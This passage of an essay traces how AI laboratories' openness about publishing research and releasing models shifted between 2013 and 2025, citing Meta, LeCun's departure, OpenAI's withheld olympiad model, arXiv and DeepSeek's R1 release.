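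The drawbacks of publishing had changed more than the benefits. In 2013 a paper on neural networks might have helped a competitor improve one feature of a search engine or a phone. By 2025 the laboratories were selling their models directly, so a paper could help a competitor improve its main product. Very high pay can also make up for losing the right to publish, and a researcher has less reason to leave over secrecy if the other leading laboratories are secretive too. The recruitment explanation leaves out what companies lose by publishing, but it works reasonably well for 2013, when that loss was small.

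Meta had been the most open of the large American companies with its trained models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some in the research laboratory that LeCun had founded. The next month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company. He said he wanted to continue his own research programme there, so his departure is better evidence of a disagreement about what to study than about publication.

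Laboratories have also kept some of their strongest models private, at least for a time. When OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, it said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. Google also kept its YouTube network private in 2013, but it published the design and training method in enough detail for Stanford to build a similar one.

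Much of the system that researchers built before 2014 is still open. Anyone can read papers on arXiv, which is now an independent non-profit, and the reviews of ICLR submissions are still public. Some companies release trained models that compete with the best private ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model along with the trained weights, which anyone could use commercially. It kept the training data private, as Google had done with its news articles.
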